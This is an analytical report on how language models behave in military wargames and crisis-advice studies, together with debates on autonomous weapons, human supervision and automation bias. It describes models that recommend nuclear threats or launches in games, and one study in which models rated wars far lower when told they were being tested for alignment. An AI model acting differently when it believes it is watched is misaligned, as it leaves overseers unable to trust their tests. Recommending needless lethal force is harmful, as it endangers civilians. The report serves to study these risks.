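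Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. About half were about how far to escalate a crisis, and in these a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. The rest were about building nuclear weapons, limiting them or stopping another country from getting them. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and how urgent the danger sounded. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

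The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Almost all of these answers recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using them in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

This result can't be compared directly with Payne's, although the two seem to conflict, because it is a share of answers and his is a share of games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 per cent of the games would include at least one. That accounts for roughly half of the gap between the two studies. The rest probably comes from the rewards for escalating, the briefings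 and each side escalating in response to the other.

The advice was also inconsistent, so an officer who asked once could not know whether the model would give the same answer again. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Agreement among all five answers is a demanding standard, since even a model that gave its most common answer 84 or 85 per cent of the time would meet it on only about 43 per cent of prompts. But many prompts produced less stable answers than that, and on a third of them, fewer than four of the five answers agreed.

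Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and the one that most often recommended not escalating, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

A multiple-choice question can force a model to recommend something it would never have suggested. To test for this, Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of the prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option and asked what the model would do instead. Models chose that option in 12 of 64 escalation answers and in 28 of 72 answers on the other subjects. Most of their proposals combined listed options or attached conditions to them. Two of the researchers compared the proposals with the original options without seeing each other's judgements. For 28 of the 40 proposals, at least one researcher matched the proposal to the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight moved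 towards restraint or cooperation and four towards force.

So the menu of options distorted the answers somewhat, more often towards force than away from it, but it does not seem to have caused the models' tendency to make nuclear threats. The check on escalation covered only eight prompts, which is few for such an important question.

### The effect of telling a model that it is being tested

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested the newest models in these experiments, 20 in all, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model played a national leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. The briefing listed five factors, each either low or high: the chance of success, support at home, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. This gives 32 possible wars. Each model rated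 its willingness to start each war from 0 to 100, ten times per war.

The average rating was 20.7. The chance of success influenced the rating most for 17 of the 20 models, and the number of civilian victims influenced it most for the other three. On average, changing the number of civilian victims from low to high moved the rating about 70 per cent as far as changing the chance of success did.

Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. The average rating fell to 7.3, and every model became less willing to go to war. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 27 to almost zero. Civilian victims were now the biggest influence on 12 models.

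The sentence did not clearly make the models give more weight to civilians. After Chupilkin adjusted for the lower ratings, the average weight on civilian victims had hardly changed. The models mainly gave less weight to winning and to support at home.

Chupilkin points out that this does not show deception. A sentence about human values is also a hint about what to consider, and a general who heard that an ethics board would read the answers might well respond the same way. But a tester who tells a military model the purpose of the test will probably get a more peaceful answer than a commander would.

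"High" civilian victims could mean 500 people or 500,000, so the ratings can't be used to calculate how the models value one life against another. The experiment also asked models to rate attacks meant to change another country's policy, which the United Nations Charter forbids, so a law-abiding adviser would rate all 32 wars at zero. The models gave low ratings, averaging 20.7, but they still weighed the benefits of an illegal war against its harms.

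### Disregard for life, role-play or the rules of the game

A model might escalate because it gives human life too little weight. It might be imitating the hard-headed strategists common in its training text. Or the researchers might have built a game in which escalation is the sensible move. All three explanations can be partly true, but they have different implications for an army, since a better game would solve only the last problem.

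*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models disregard human life. Nine models advised the only nuclear-armed side in the last round of a contest over an invented resource. Launching a nuclear weapon always won and carried no risk of retaliation. In one version, the model's side was certain to win anyway, so a launch would only destroy the other country. In the English runs of this version, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in all 30 of their runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, although it launched in 90 per cent of runs when its side would otherwise have lost.

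Touchent presented the task as a board game, because some models refuse to answer when someone asks them directly about a nuclear strike. The instructions told the adviser to win and did not mention people. Killing a country for no benefit therefore may not show indifference to human life, since the model may have treated the country as a piece in a game.

The models' written reasoning suggests that some of them give weight to lives when that reasoning mentions them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 1 of 13 runs when its English reasoning about the needless launch used moral words such as "civilians", and in 11 of 17 when it used none. In a separate experiment, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese, where it mentioned moral costs much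 more often. The words may accompany the decision without causing it. Still, a model with no concern for life should not behave so differently after a change of language.

A model that gives weight to lives only when its input draws attention to them may not do so often in military use, because military documents are written in terms of targets, effects and degraded capabilities.

There is fairly good evidence that the models were role-playing. In Payne's games, they wrote about credibility, resolve and windows of opportunity much as Cold War strategists did, and Payne notes that some Cold War strategic writing treats small nuclear weapons as usable. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. The models may have been predicting what each government would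 do. Some of the difference may also reflect good advice, because nuclear doctrines differ between countries.

Escalation in role-play matters because a model that an army uses as a war planner will also be playing a role. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not tell them that they were in a simulation. The models escalated anyway, though it is unclear whether they believed the consequences were real.

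The rules and available actions strongly affect how models behave, as Payne's territorial rewards and Drinkall's list of strikes show. But models also behave differently from one another under identical rules. LLaMA-3.1 hit civilian targets nearly four times as often as Gemini-2.5. In one of Payne's scenarios, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

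GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, so its results help to test the explanations. It launched in almost every run of Touchent's board game. In Payne's games it was aggressive when there was a deadline and restrained otherwise. When Jensen and colleagues asked it for advice, it recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Neither a fixed contempt for human life nor a firm respect for it would easily explain that range. Most likely, the weight the model gives to lives depends on what the task appears to be. An army would therefore have to test a model in the exact setting where it planned to use it, and again whenever the instructions changed.

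### What a human control group would show

Among these studies, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues had people play the same game. Without human players, nobody can tell how much of the aggression comes from the model rather than from the game's design. If air force officers given Drinkall's menu also chose 17 dual-use targets per simulation, that figure would reflect the menu rather than the models. If the officers never chose the hospital, the models' civilian strikes would look much worse. Similarly, human players of Payne's game might also refuse to concede once they noticed that conceding lost territory.

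The existing comparison between language models and human experts gives mixed results. In the game, an American carrier group near Taiwan faces a large number of small Chinese militia boats, and the players must decide how to respond and how far to trust a new AI weapon. By the second move, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on only 8. Both models strongly favoured holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-3.5 was readier than the experts to let the AI weapon fire automatically.

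These numbers probably overstate the agreement. With 21 human teams, each team changes the frequency of an action by about five percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate difference. It also tested two models that no army would now choose.

Lamparth and colleagues' most useful finding may be that the models simulated little disagreement. The researchers told the models to simulate a discussion among six players and varied the players' backgrounds. It made no significant difference whether the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", and the discussions had what the researchers called a "farcical harmony". A real pacifist would object and might change somebody's mind. An army that replaced a planning staff with one model could lose those objections even if the model's average recommendation matched the staff's.

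*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation of a dispute over Greenland, compares models' moves with what governments did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. The historical record is a better guide than any game to how people behave in a crisis, because real leaders had cities to lose. But it is a less fair test of the models, which were playing a game, because people might also be more reckless in a game than in office. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* similarly argues that Payne's work reveals more about how models behave in games than about how people would handle a nuclear crisis.

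Jensen and colleagues left out a human comparison because experts can disagree starkly, so a fair comparison would need many people from different backgrounds. Chupilkin's experiment would be much easier to repeat with people. An officer could rate all 32 wars in less than an hour, and half the officers could first read that someone was testing their alignment with human values.

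## Could a machine be more humane than a soldier?

Soldiers kill some civilians because they are frightened, exhausted or furious about a dead friend, and machines feel none of these things. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has built the best-known moral case for autonomous weapons on that difference. He expects the weapons to break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, though not to behave perfectly. If he is right, an army that refuses to use them will be accepting more civilian deaths.

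Arkin has written that he hopes nobody will ever need such weapons and that he is "against killing in all its manifold forms". But he assumes wars will continue, and he thinks the number of civilians who die in them now is unacceptable.

### How badly do soldiers behave?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin gives six reasons to expect that machines will eventually behave more humanely than soldiers. The most persuasive is that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier who sees a man reach into his coat has to guess what the man will pull out, and a wrong guess may be fatal. An army can accept losing a robot, so the robot can wait to find out. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people, to combine information faster and to feel no anger. People under stress tend to see what they expect to see, which may have contributed to the Vincennes disaster,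 and robots need not share this tendency. A robot that serves alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might discourage them from committing any.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes largely from a US Army mental health survey in Iraq. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in August and September 2006, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. About 10 per cent admitted unnecessarily hitting or kicking a non-combatant or damaging Iraqi property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Over a third would allow torture to save a comrade. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people, which supports Arkin's view that anger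 clouds soldiers' judgement.

But there is no comparable data on robots in the same conditions, and most of the mistreatment the troops admitted to was far less serious than killing. A robot won't lash out in anger, but it might shoot someone whom an angry soldier would only have kicked.

Soldiers can also improve with training. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) describes a study of an American brigade in Iraq. Officers led their own troops through 60 to 90 minutes of discussion, using clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. The researchers compared anonymous surveys of randomly chosen soldiers before and after the training.

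| Soldiers' answers | All units, 2006 | All units, 2007 | Brigade before training | Brigade after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had damaged property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% | 36.0% | 58.9% |

Some of the improvement may not be real. There was no untrained comparison group, the two surveys covered different months of the deployment, and soldiers whose own officers had led the discussions probably knew which answers the officers wanted. Still, an army that wants fewer crimes could start with these discussions, which take only an hour. A fair test of a robot would compare it with well-led, well-trained soldiers rather than with the angriest tenth of an exhausted army.

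### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin also designed software to make a robot obey the law. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a program that sits between a robot's ordinary control software and its weapons. The program is named after the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

1. The control software proposes an attack, such as a strike on a convoy.
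2. The robot's perception software labels the target as combatant or non-combatant and attaches a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it can move to get a better view.
3. The governor turns the scene into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark", and checks them against a list of prohibitions. A single match stops the attack. Changing the prohibitions that come from the laws of war requires two keys.
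4. The governor then looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If it finds none, the robot holds fire even though nothing forbids the attack.
5. Starting with the most effective weapon, the governor searches for the release point that would do the least harm. If the harm is still too great, it tries a weaker weapon.
6. If some combination passes, the robot fires. Otherwise the governor cancels the attack and reports which rule stopped it.

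The limit on harm in step 5 depends on the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. A table allows no collateral damage for a target rated 1, a low level for 2, a medium level for 3 or 4, and a high level for 5.

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral and proposed to attack. The governor blocked the strike because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a place where a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

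In the taxi example, the governor's "ethics" consisted of applying a table, written by people, under which a few civilian deaths were acceptable for a convoy. It made no judgement of its own about what a passenger's life is worth, and it would apply a much worse table in the same way. The entries were hypothetical, but an army that deployed the system would have to choose real ones. The law leaves "excessive" harm to judgement, but the system would decide it by looking up an entry in the table.

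The governor also relies on accurate perception, which Arkin and colleagues acknowledge is a major assumption. In the simulation, the software correctly recognised the soldiers, the hospital and the taxi. If a real drone confidently mistook civilian mourners in an open field for soldiers, the strike could pass every later check. The US Air Force's overconfident missile detector would have passed many certainty thresholds. A strike on the girls' school in Minab might also have passed the governor's prohibitions, because the school's record was reportedly out of date. The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes a similar objection in *Robots and Respect* (2016), where he criticises the idea that designing "ethical robots" avoids the problem of telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones.

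Arkin lists target recognition among the "daunting problems" that remain, along with translating the laws of war into a form machines can use. So the governor is best seen as a safeguard against one kind of failure, in which a system has the relevant facts and attacks anyway. Soldiers do fail this way, and a program that reliably didn't would be worth having.

### Heller's realistic soldier

Some of Arkin's critics say that war requires human understanding. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that these critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and always does what he decides to do.

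Heller takes an example from Human Rights Watch in which children point realistic toy guns at a soldier while their mother looks on in fear. The group expected a human soldier to recognise the fear and the game. Heller points out that the soldier must read the mother's expression, see that the children are playing, infer that they are not taking part in the fighting, and lower his weapon before he fires in self-defence. In Heller's altered version, the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just watched a friend die, the children are fifteen-year-old boys, and he may well shoot.

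Laboratory research supports Heller's doubts about people. In experiments by Joshua Correll and colleagues, participants had to decide quickly whether to shoot men holding guns or harmless objects, and they mistakenly shot Black men more often than white men. Kevin Fleming and colleagues found that American military cadets more often mistook tools for weapons after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. People also tend to confuse fear with sadness and sadness with anger, a mistake that could be fatal for the mother in the example.

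The evidence that machines would do better is weaker. Heller argues that they can recognise uniforms, citing a Chinese system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. This is little evidence of whether machines or people would do better in a smoky street full of people trying not to look like soldiers. Software can also learn bias from human decisions. If engineers had trained a weapon on the cadets' answers, it would probably have acquired the cadets' prejudice.

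Heller is confident that it is "only a matter of time" before machines follow the law better than soldiers do. In 2023, he also thought that machine common sense probably required technology decades away. Large AI models have since become much better at interpreting unusual situations, which strengthens his case, but they are too large to run on a small drone.

In a 2013 article, Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, and the military lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher defended autonomous weapons on the grounds that existing law can already cover them. The law bans a weapon outright if nobody can direct it at a military target or if it causes needless suffering, and autonomy alone does not make either true. The ordinary rules still limit how people use the weapon, so a drone that recognises tanks but sometimes mistakes buses for them might be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful on a motorway.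 In a passage that Heller quotes, Schmitt and Thurnher add that pilots already attack targets beyond visual range without any "emotional sensitivity" to the people they hit.

Schmitt is right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but commanders may still find it hard to obey that law when using them. The ICRC (2026) agrees that the existing rules apply but is still calling for new binding ones.

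### Mercy and refusal

In March 1968, American soldiers murdered several hundred Vietnamese villagers at My Lai. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of fleeing civilians and got the civilians out alive. No rule in a targeting program would have made a machine do that. Human Rights Watch calls compassion a key safeguard against killing civilians. Thompson's rescue supports that view, but many soldiers at My Lai obeyed orders to kill.

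Compassion can also save enemy soldiers whom the law allows an army to kill. Leveringhaus argues that a person can refuse to fire at the last moment, whereas a weapon that has picked its target will carry out its program. Killing a soldier may be permissible without being desirable, so he thinks something is lost when nobody can change the decision. He accepts that saving enough lives could justify the loss.

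Heller gives little weight to mercy. He recalls that at Anzio, Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German wandering in the open, enjoying the spring weather, and frightened him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German might later have murdered prisoners. That is possible, but he might also have spent the rest of the war in a camp, and one episode can't show which outcome is more common.

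Heller's other objections are stronger. Compassion doesn't protect people from a bomber crew that never sees them. It also can't prevent deaths by mistake, which he considers by far the most common kind. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another of 50 per cent for Afghanistan. For the later air campaign against Islamic State, the American military found 4 per cent and the New York Times found 17 per cent, though the wars and the methods of counting differ. If the true share is nearer the lower figures, better target recognition would save fewer people than Heller supposes.

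He also says that soldiers obey criminal orders more often than they refuse them, and that engineers could program a weapon never to attack anyone it identified as a civilian, whatever its operator wanted. That would help a lot against a vengeful sergeant, but much less against a government that wanted a massacre, because the government would control the software. In Arkin's design, two people with keys can rewrite the prohibitions. A regime that relies on soldiers needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some of them may desert, warn the victims or turn on their officers. This seems a better reason to keep people involved than the hope that an individual soldier will take pity on an enemy.

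### Is it worse to be killed by a machine?

Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, thought that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it were more accurate than a soldier. He considered taking a life so grave that a human has to decide afresh each time. He thought that a machine treats its victim as an object because it cannot grasp what it is taking away, and that the victim has no chance of appealing to the attacker's humanity. Many campaigners share this intuition. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, a December 2026 post on the ICRC's law blog, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

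If Heyns was right, even a machine with flawless priorities would wrong the people it killed unless it could understand what a life is worth. His objection differs from the fear that a programming error will distort a machine's priorities. No battlefield test could show whether any AI system understands the worth of a life or only writes fluently about it.

Critics ask how an autonomous weapon differs from a missile. A shell cannot grasp the value of life either, and the gunner who fires it often doesn't know who will die. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots bombed from 15,000 feet and never saw their targets. Leveringhaus compares an autonomous weapon's choice of one enemy soldier over another with the chance that a mortar shell lands on one rather than the other. He concludes that either all these ways of killing violate human dignity, which would be an argument for pacifism, or none of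 them does. Heller adds that a torpedo in service since the 1960s attacks any submarine it finds within range, and few people have said that this violates the crew's dignity.

A defender of Heyns could answer that a person chose where the shell should go, whereas an autonomous weapon can select an individual by age, sex or behaviour. Being selected does seem worse than being killed by chance. But then the objection applies to weapons that classify people, not to all autonomous weapons, and it applies equally to an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a name on Lavender's list. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, which kill without any human choosing the victim, but largely because the mines go on killing civilians for decades, so the ban doesn't show whether the lack of human choice is itself wrong.

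The hardest problem for the dignity argument is the number of lives that autonomous weapons might save. Heller quotes Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, philosophers who oppose the weapons on moral grounds. They grant that cutting civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh their objection. Sparrow similarly accepts that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for the weapons. Rejecting them in that case would mean 9,000 more civilians died so that a human being could make the decision to kill, which would be hard to justify to those people. If the weapons saved nobody, or if the only evidence that they saved lives were a manufacturer's promise, dignity would be a good reason to do without them.

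### Killing without anger

Arkin sees a machine's lack of anger, fear and desire for revenge as an advantage. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, reply that some of the worst killing in history was calm and well organised. In the Second Boer War, the British swept the South African countryside to deprive guerrillas of support. Renic and Schwarz quote an account of drives "organised like a sporting shoot", with success measured by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. The British also cleared out women and children because they could help to sustain the guerrillas, so removing the soldiers' anger would not have helped those families.

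Renic and Schwarz see a common pattern in colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide. Officials sort people into a category, which leaves individuals no way to show that they are innocent. The killing becomes a routine task, divided among so many people that nobody feels responsible for it. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons necessarily work like this, since they have to classify people before attacking them. They also worry that operators may come to think of the targets as data and of themselves as parts of a process.

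All of this happened without autonomous weapons, so it is evidence about organisations more than about machines. Arkin could say that the British in South Africa needed better rules, and that a machine whose governor had a rule against harming civilians would have refused to carry out the sweeps. But the people who planned the sweeps would also have written the rules. Arkin lists cold motives such as military usefulness among the reasons people kill civilians, and he says that such thinking is alien to AI. A machine without those motives could still kill civilians if the people giving its orders had them. His article also warns of "numbed killing" by drone crews who work thousands of miles from their victims, which is close to what Renic and Schwarz fear.

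Heller says that autonomous weapons "do not 'decide'" and only carry out the targeting rules that people give them. Renic and Schwarz call this true but incomplete, because engineers train modern systems as well as programming them. A drone that fires when an image matches a database is following a rule somebody wrote, but a trained system that treats rescue workers as militants is following a pattern that nobody wrote and perhaps nobody noticed. They add that engineers improve such systems by correcting errors, and in war people may die before anyone finds the error.

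The history Renic and Schwarz describe shows that a lack of hatred is poor protection for people whom an army has put in the wrong category. But they don't have the numbers to show that dispassionate armies kill more civilians than angry ones, and Arkin doesn't have the numbers to show that such armies kill fewer.

Heller himself thinks the best objection to autonomous weapons is that, if they reduce casualties, democratic governments may find it easier to start wars. A weapon that halved the civilian deaths in each war would not reduce the total if it led to twice as many wars of the same size. Heller notes that most weapons of the past century have had a similar effect. Leveringhaus doubts that anyone can measure this effect, since nobody knows which wars would have happened otherwise.

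### When nobody can fairly be blamed

Sparrow argued in 2007 that it would be wrong to use highly autonomous weapons unless somebody could be held responsible for what they did. His argument for a responsibility gap can be set out in six steps:

1. It is permissible to kill in war only if somebody can fairly answer for any wrongful death.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon may attack people whom nobody intended or expected it to attack.
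3. Its makers could not predict or control that attack, so it would be unfair to blame them.
4. The commander who launched it could not predict or control the attack either.
5. Nobody can meaningfully blame or punish a machine.
6. So nobody can fairly answer for some of the deaths, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

Step 4 is the weakest. A commander who cannot predict exactly what a weapon will do may still know that it is unpredictable. As Leveringhaus argues, choosing to release it near civilians anyway can be reckless. For the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, there is hardly any gap in responsibility, because somebody sent the drone to a petrol station in a city.

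A weapon's makers may also be at fault. Heller imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it may not have known that it could make this mistake, but the programmer who tested it may have. Having many people involved can therefore make it easier to find someone responsible, and the software may keep a better record of their choices than a rifle does, but this helps only if one of them knew the mistake was possible.

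States can answer for deaths even when individuals can't. Leveringhaus mentions Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan in 2012 and murdered civilians. The United States compensated the families although he had acted without orders. Governments could do the same for deaths caused by autonomous weapons. Compensation is better than nothing, but it gives an officer little personal reason to be careful. Leveringhaus also challenges step 1. Many philosophers think that whether a killing is permissible depends mainly on whether the victim was a legitimate target, not on whether anyone can answer for it. But this objection helps little when the victim was a civilian, who is not a legitimate target.

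Criminal law is a harder problem. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. An officer who launches a weapon knowing that it might kill civilians, and hoping that it won't, is reckless but may not meet that standard. Heller notes that recklessness is sometimes enough under customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but that rule doesn't cover weapons, because a weapon can't commit a crime.

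The gap is widest for errors in training, such as Lavender's reported mislabelling of rescue workers. If a rescue worker died as a result, the engineers may not have foreseen the strike and the officers may not have known about the label. Everyone involved could have been careless without intending to kill a civilian.

Heller's best reply is that armies already have a responsibility gap. The Pentagon punished nobody for the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, even though people had chosen the target. The gap counts against machines only if they widen it. They probably do, because they add engineers, suppliers and testers to the people who can blame someone else for a mistake. But a government could narrow the gap by making one named officer answerable for each deployment and by punishing recklessness as well as intent.

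### Better conduct and human values

Whether a machine can behave better than soldiers on average is a separate question from whether it must share human values to do so.

For some tasks, a machine would probably be more humane than a soldier on average. A machine that attacks only warships in open sea has few opportunities to harm civilians and no temptation to take revenge. Nobody knows whether a machine would be more humane in a crowded city. To find out, researchers would have to test soldiers and machines in the same situations and count both wrongful attacks and missed threats. Arkin's survey figures and Heller's laboratory experiments can't replace that test.

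An average can also hide the worst outcome. Suppose that 1,000 soldiers each have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly killing one person during a campaign, independently of one another. They will wrongly kill about ten people, and almost never more than 25. Now suppose that an army replaces them with 1,000 copies of a machine that makes no mistakes unless its software has a particular fault, which would make every copy wrongly kill one person. If the chance of the fault is 1 in 200, the average is five deaths, half the soldiers' figure. But 199 campaigns out of 200 will have no wrongful deaths, and the other will have 1,000. Soldiers' crimes can also spread through a unit, especially after an ambush or under a bad commander, so real armies are less safe than this example suggests, but soldiers don't all run the same software, where a single fault could affect every one of them.

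A machine can behave well at a narrow task without sharing human values. Arkin's governor has no concept of a life, but with accurate perception and decent rules it could still do better than an enraged platoon. Sharing human values would not be enough either, because a machine that had learned to value Iraqi civilians exactly as the troops in the 2006 survey did would be no more humane than those troops.

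A system's values matter more when the rules leave a lot undecided. A drone ordered to hit tanks in a desert has few choices to make, but software that plans a whole campaign has to choose among thousands of lawful options, some of which would kill far more people than others. A list of prohibitions can't settle all those choices.

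## Can human supervision and testing catch a system with the wrong values?

No list of rules can settle every choice in advance, so armed forces also promise to keep people in charge and to test their systems before using them. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) discusses a typical combination of meaningful human control, limits built into the design, and oversight throughout a system's life. The best evidence on how well people supervise lethal machines comes from two air-defence systems that are far simpler than modern AI.

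### The crew that ignored its computer

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The plane had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield that both airliners and fighters used. The ship's new radar and combat-control system, Aegis, tracked it accurately. The recorded data show the plane climbing steadily, but the crew told their captain that a fighter was diving towards the ship.

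The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes how the crew came to mistake the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Soon after take-off, an operator queried the aircraft's identification signal and got back a code that Iranian F-14s used. The code may have come from a military plane on the ground, because the operator had pointed the query at the airfield and it did not follow the airliner automatically. The code never appeared again, but the crew had already labelled the airliner an F-14. Only one officer questioned the label, suggesting that the aircraft might be a commercial flight.

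A petty officer then began reporting, louder and louder, that the aircraft was losing height, although his own display showed it gaining height. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the same figures on his console but passed the report on without checking them. He told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had found reliable. Medical experts suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening unconsciously rejects information that doesn't fit.

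The captain was also fighting Iranian gunboats, with one of his guns out of action. He decided to fire only about seven minutes after the airliner was first detected, and he had less than a minute to decide once it came within about ten miles.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last warning of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted it, because the plane was flying straight at the ship, had not answered warnings, and was low enough to attack even while climbing. He found no culpable conduct on board and put most of the blame on Iran. Crist's view seems the more natural reading of the testimony, though both men were judging their own side. The ship's large screens had not shown whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and the chairman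 did recommend adding this.

This case counts against the view that having a person in the loop makes a weapon safe. A machine that fired only at descending aircraft would have spared the airliner, though one that fired at any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings would not. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*, officials said that the radars of two nearby American frigates had shown the plane flying level or rising. The newspaper's editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* also noted that at least one other ship had the same information and interpreted it correctly. The captain of the Vincennes commanded both frigates that morning, but their readings did not stop him from firing.

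### The crews that trusted theirs

Fifteen years later, American soldiers made the opposite mistake. Patriot is an army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The Tornado was coming down to land in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading directly for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's identification signal, got no reply, and fired.

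The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, traces the deaths to a series of faults. The computer's criteria were written to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than the ones Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a Tornado descending towards its base. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew did not have a wider view of the aircraft in the area. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and not on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the threat had been a real anti-radiation missile.

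In the other incident, Patriot misidentified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American batteries fired on 11 targets during the invasion, two of them friendly aircraft. Hawley, a US Army researcher, found that the army had encouraged "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". An army inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little training.

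Hawley's broader complaint is about how the operators' job changed as engineers automated more and more of Patriot over some 25 years. The operators gradually became supervisors who handled whatever the software could not, and designers paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could reasonably do them.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that operators needed more involvement and control. That would probably have helped the Patriot crews. The crew of the Vincennes, however, had plenty of control and still killed 290 people. A supervisor also needs a way to check whether the machine is right, enough time to do so, and the habit of checking.

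### An experiment on trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment to measure who is prone to it, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers measured how often people switched, and randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

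People switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was right only half the time, so it would have contradicted the participant's first answer in about half of those rounds. If people hardly ever switched when the adviser agreed with them, they switched in nearly half of the rounds where it disagreed.

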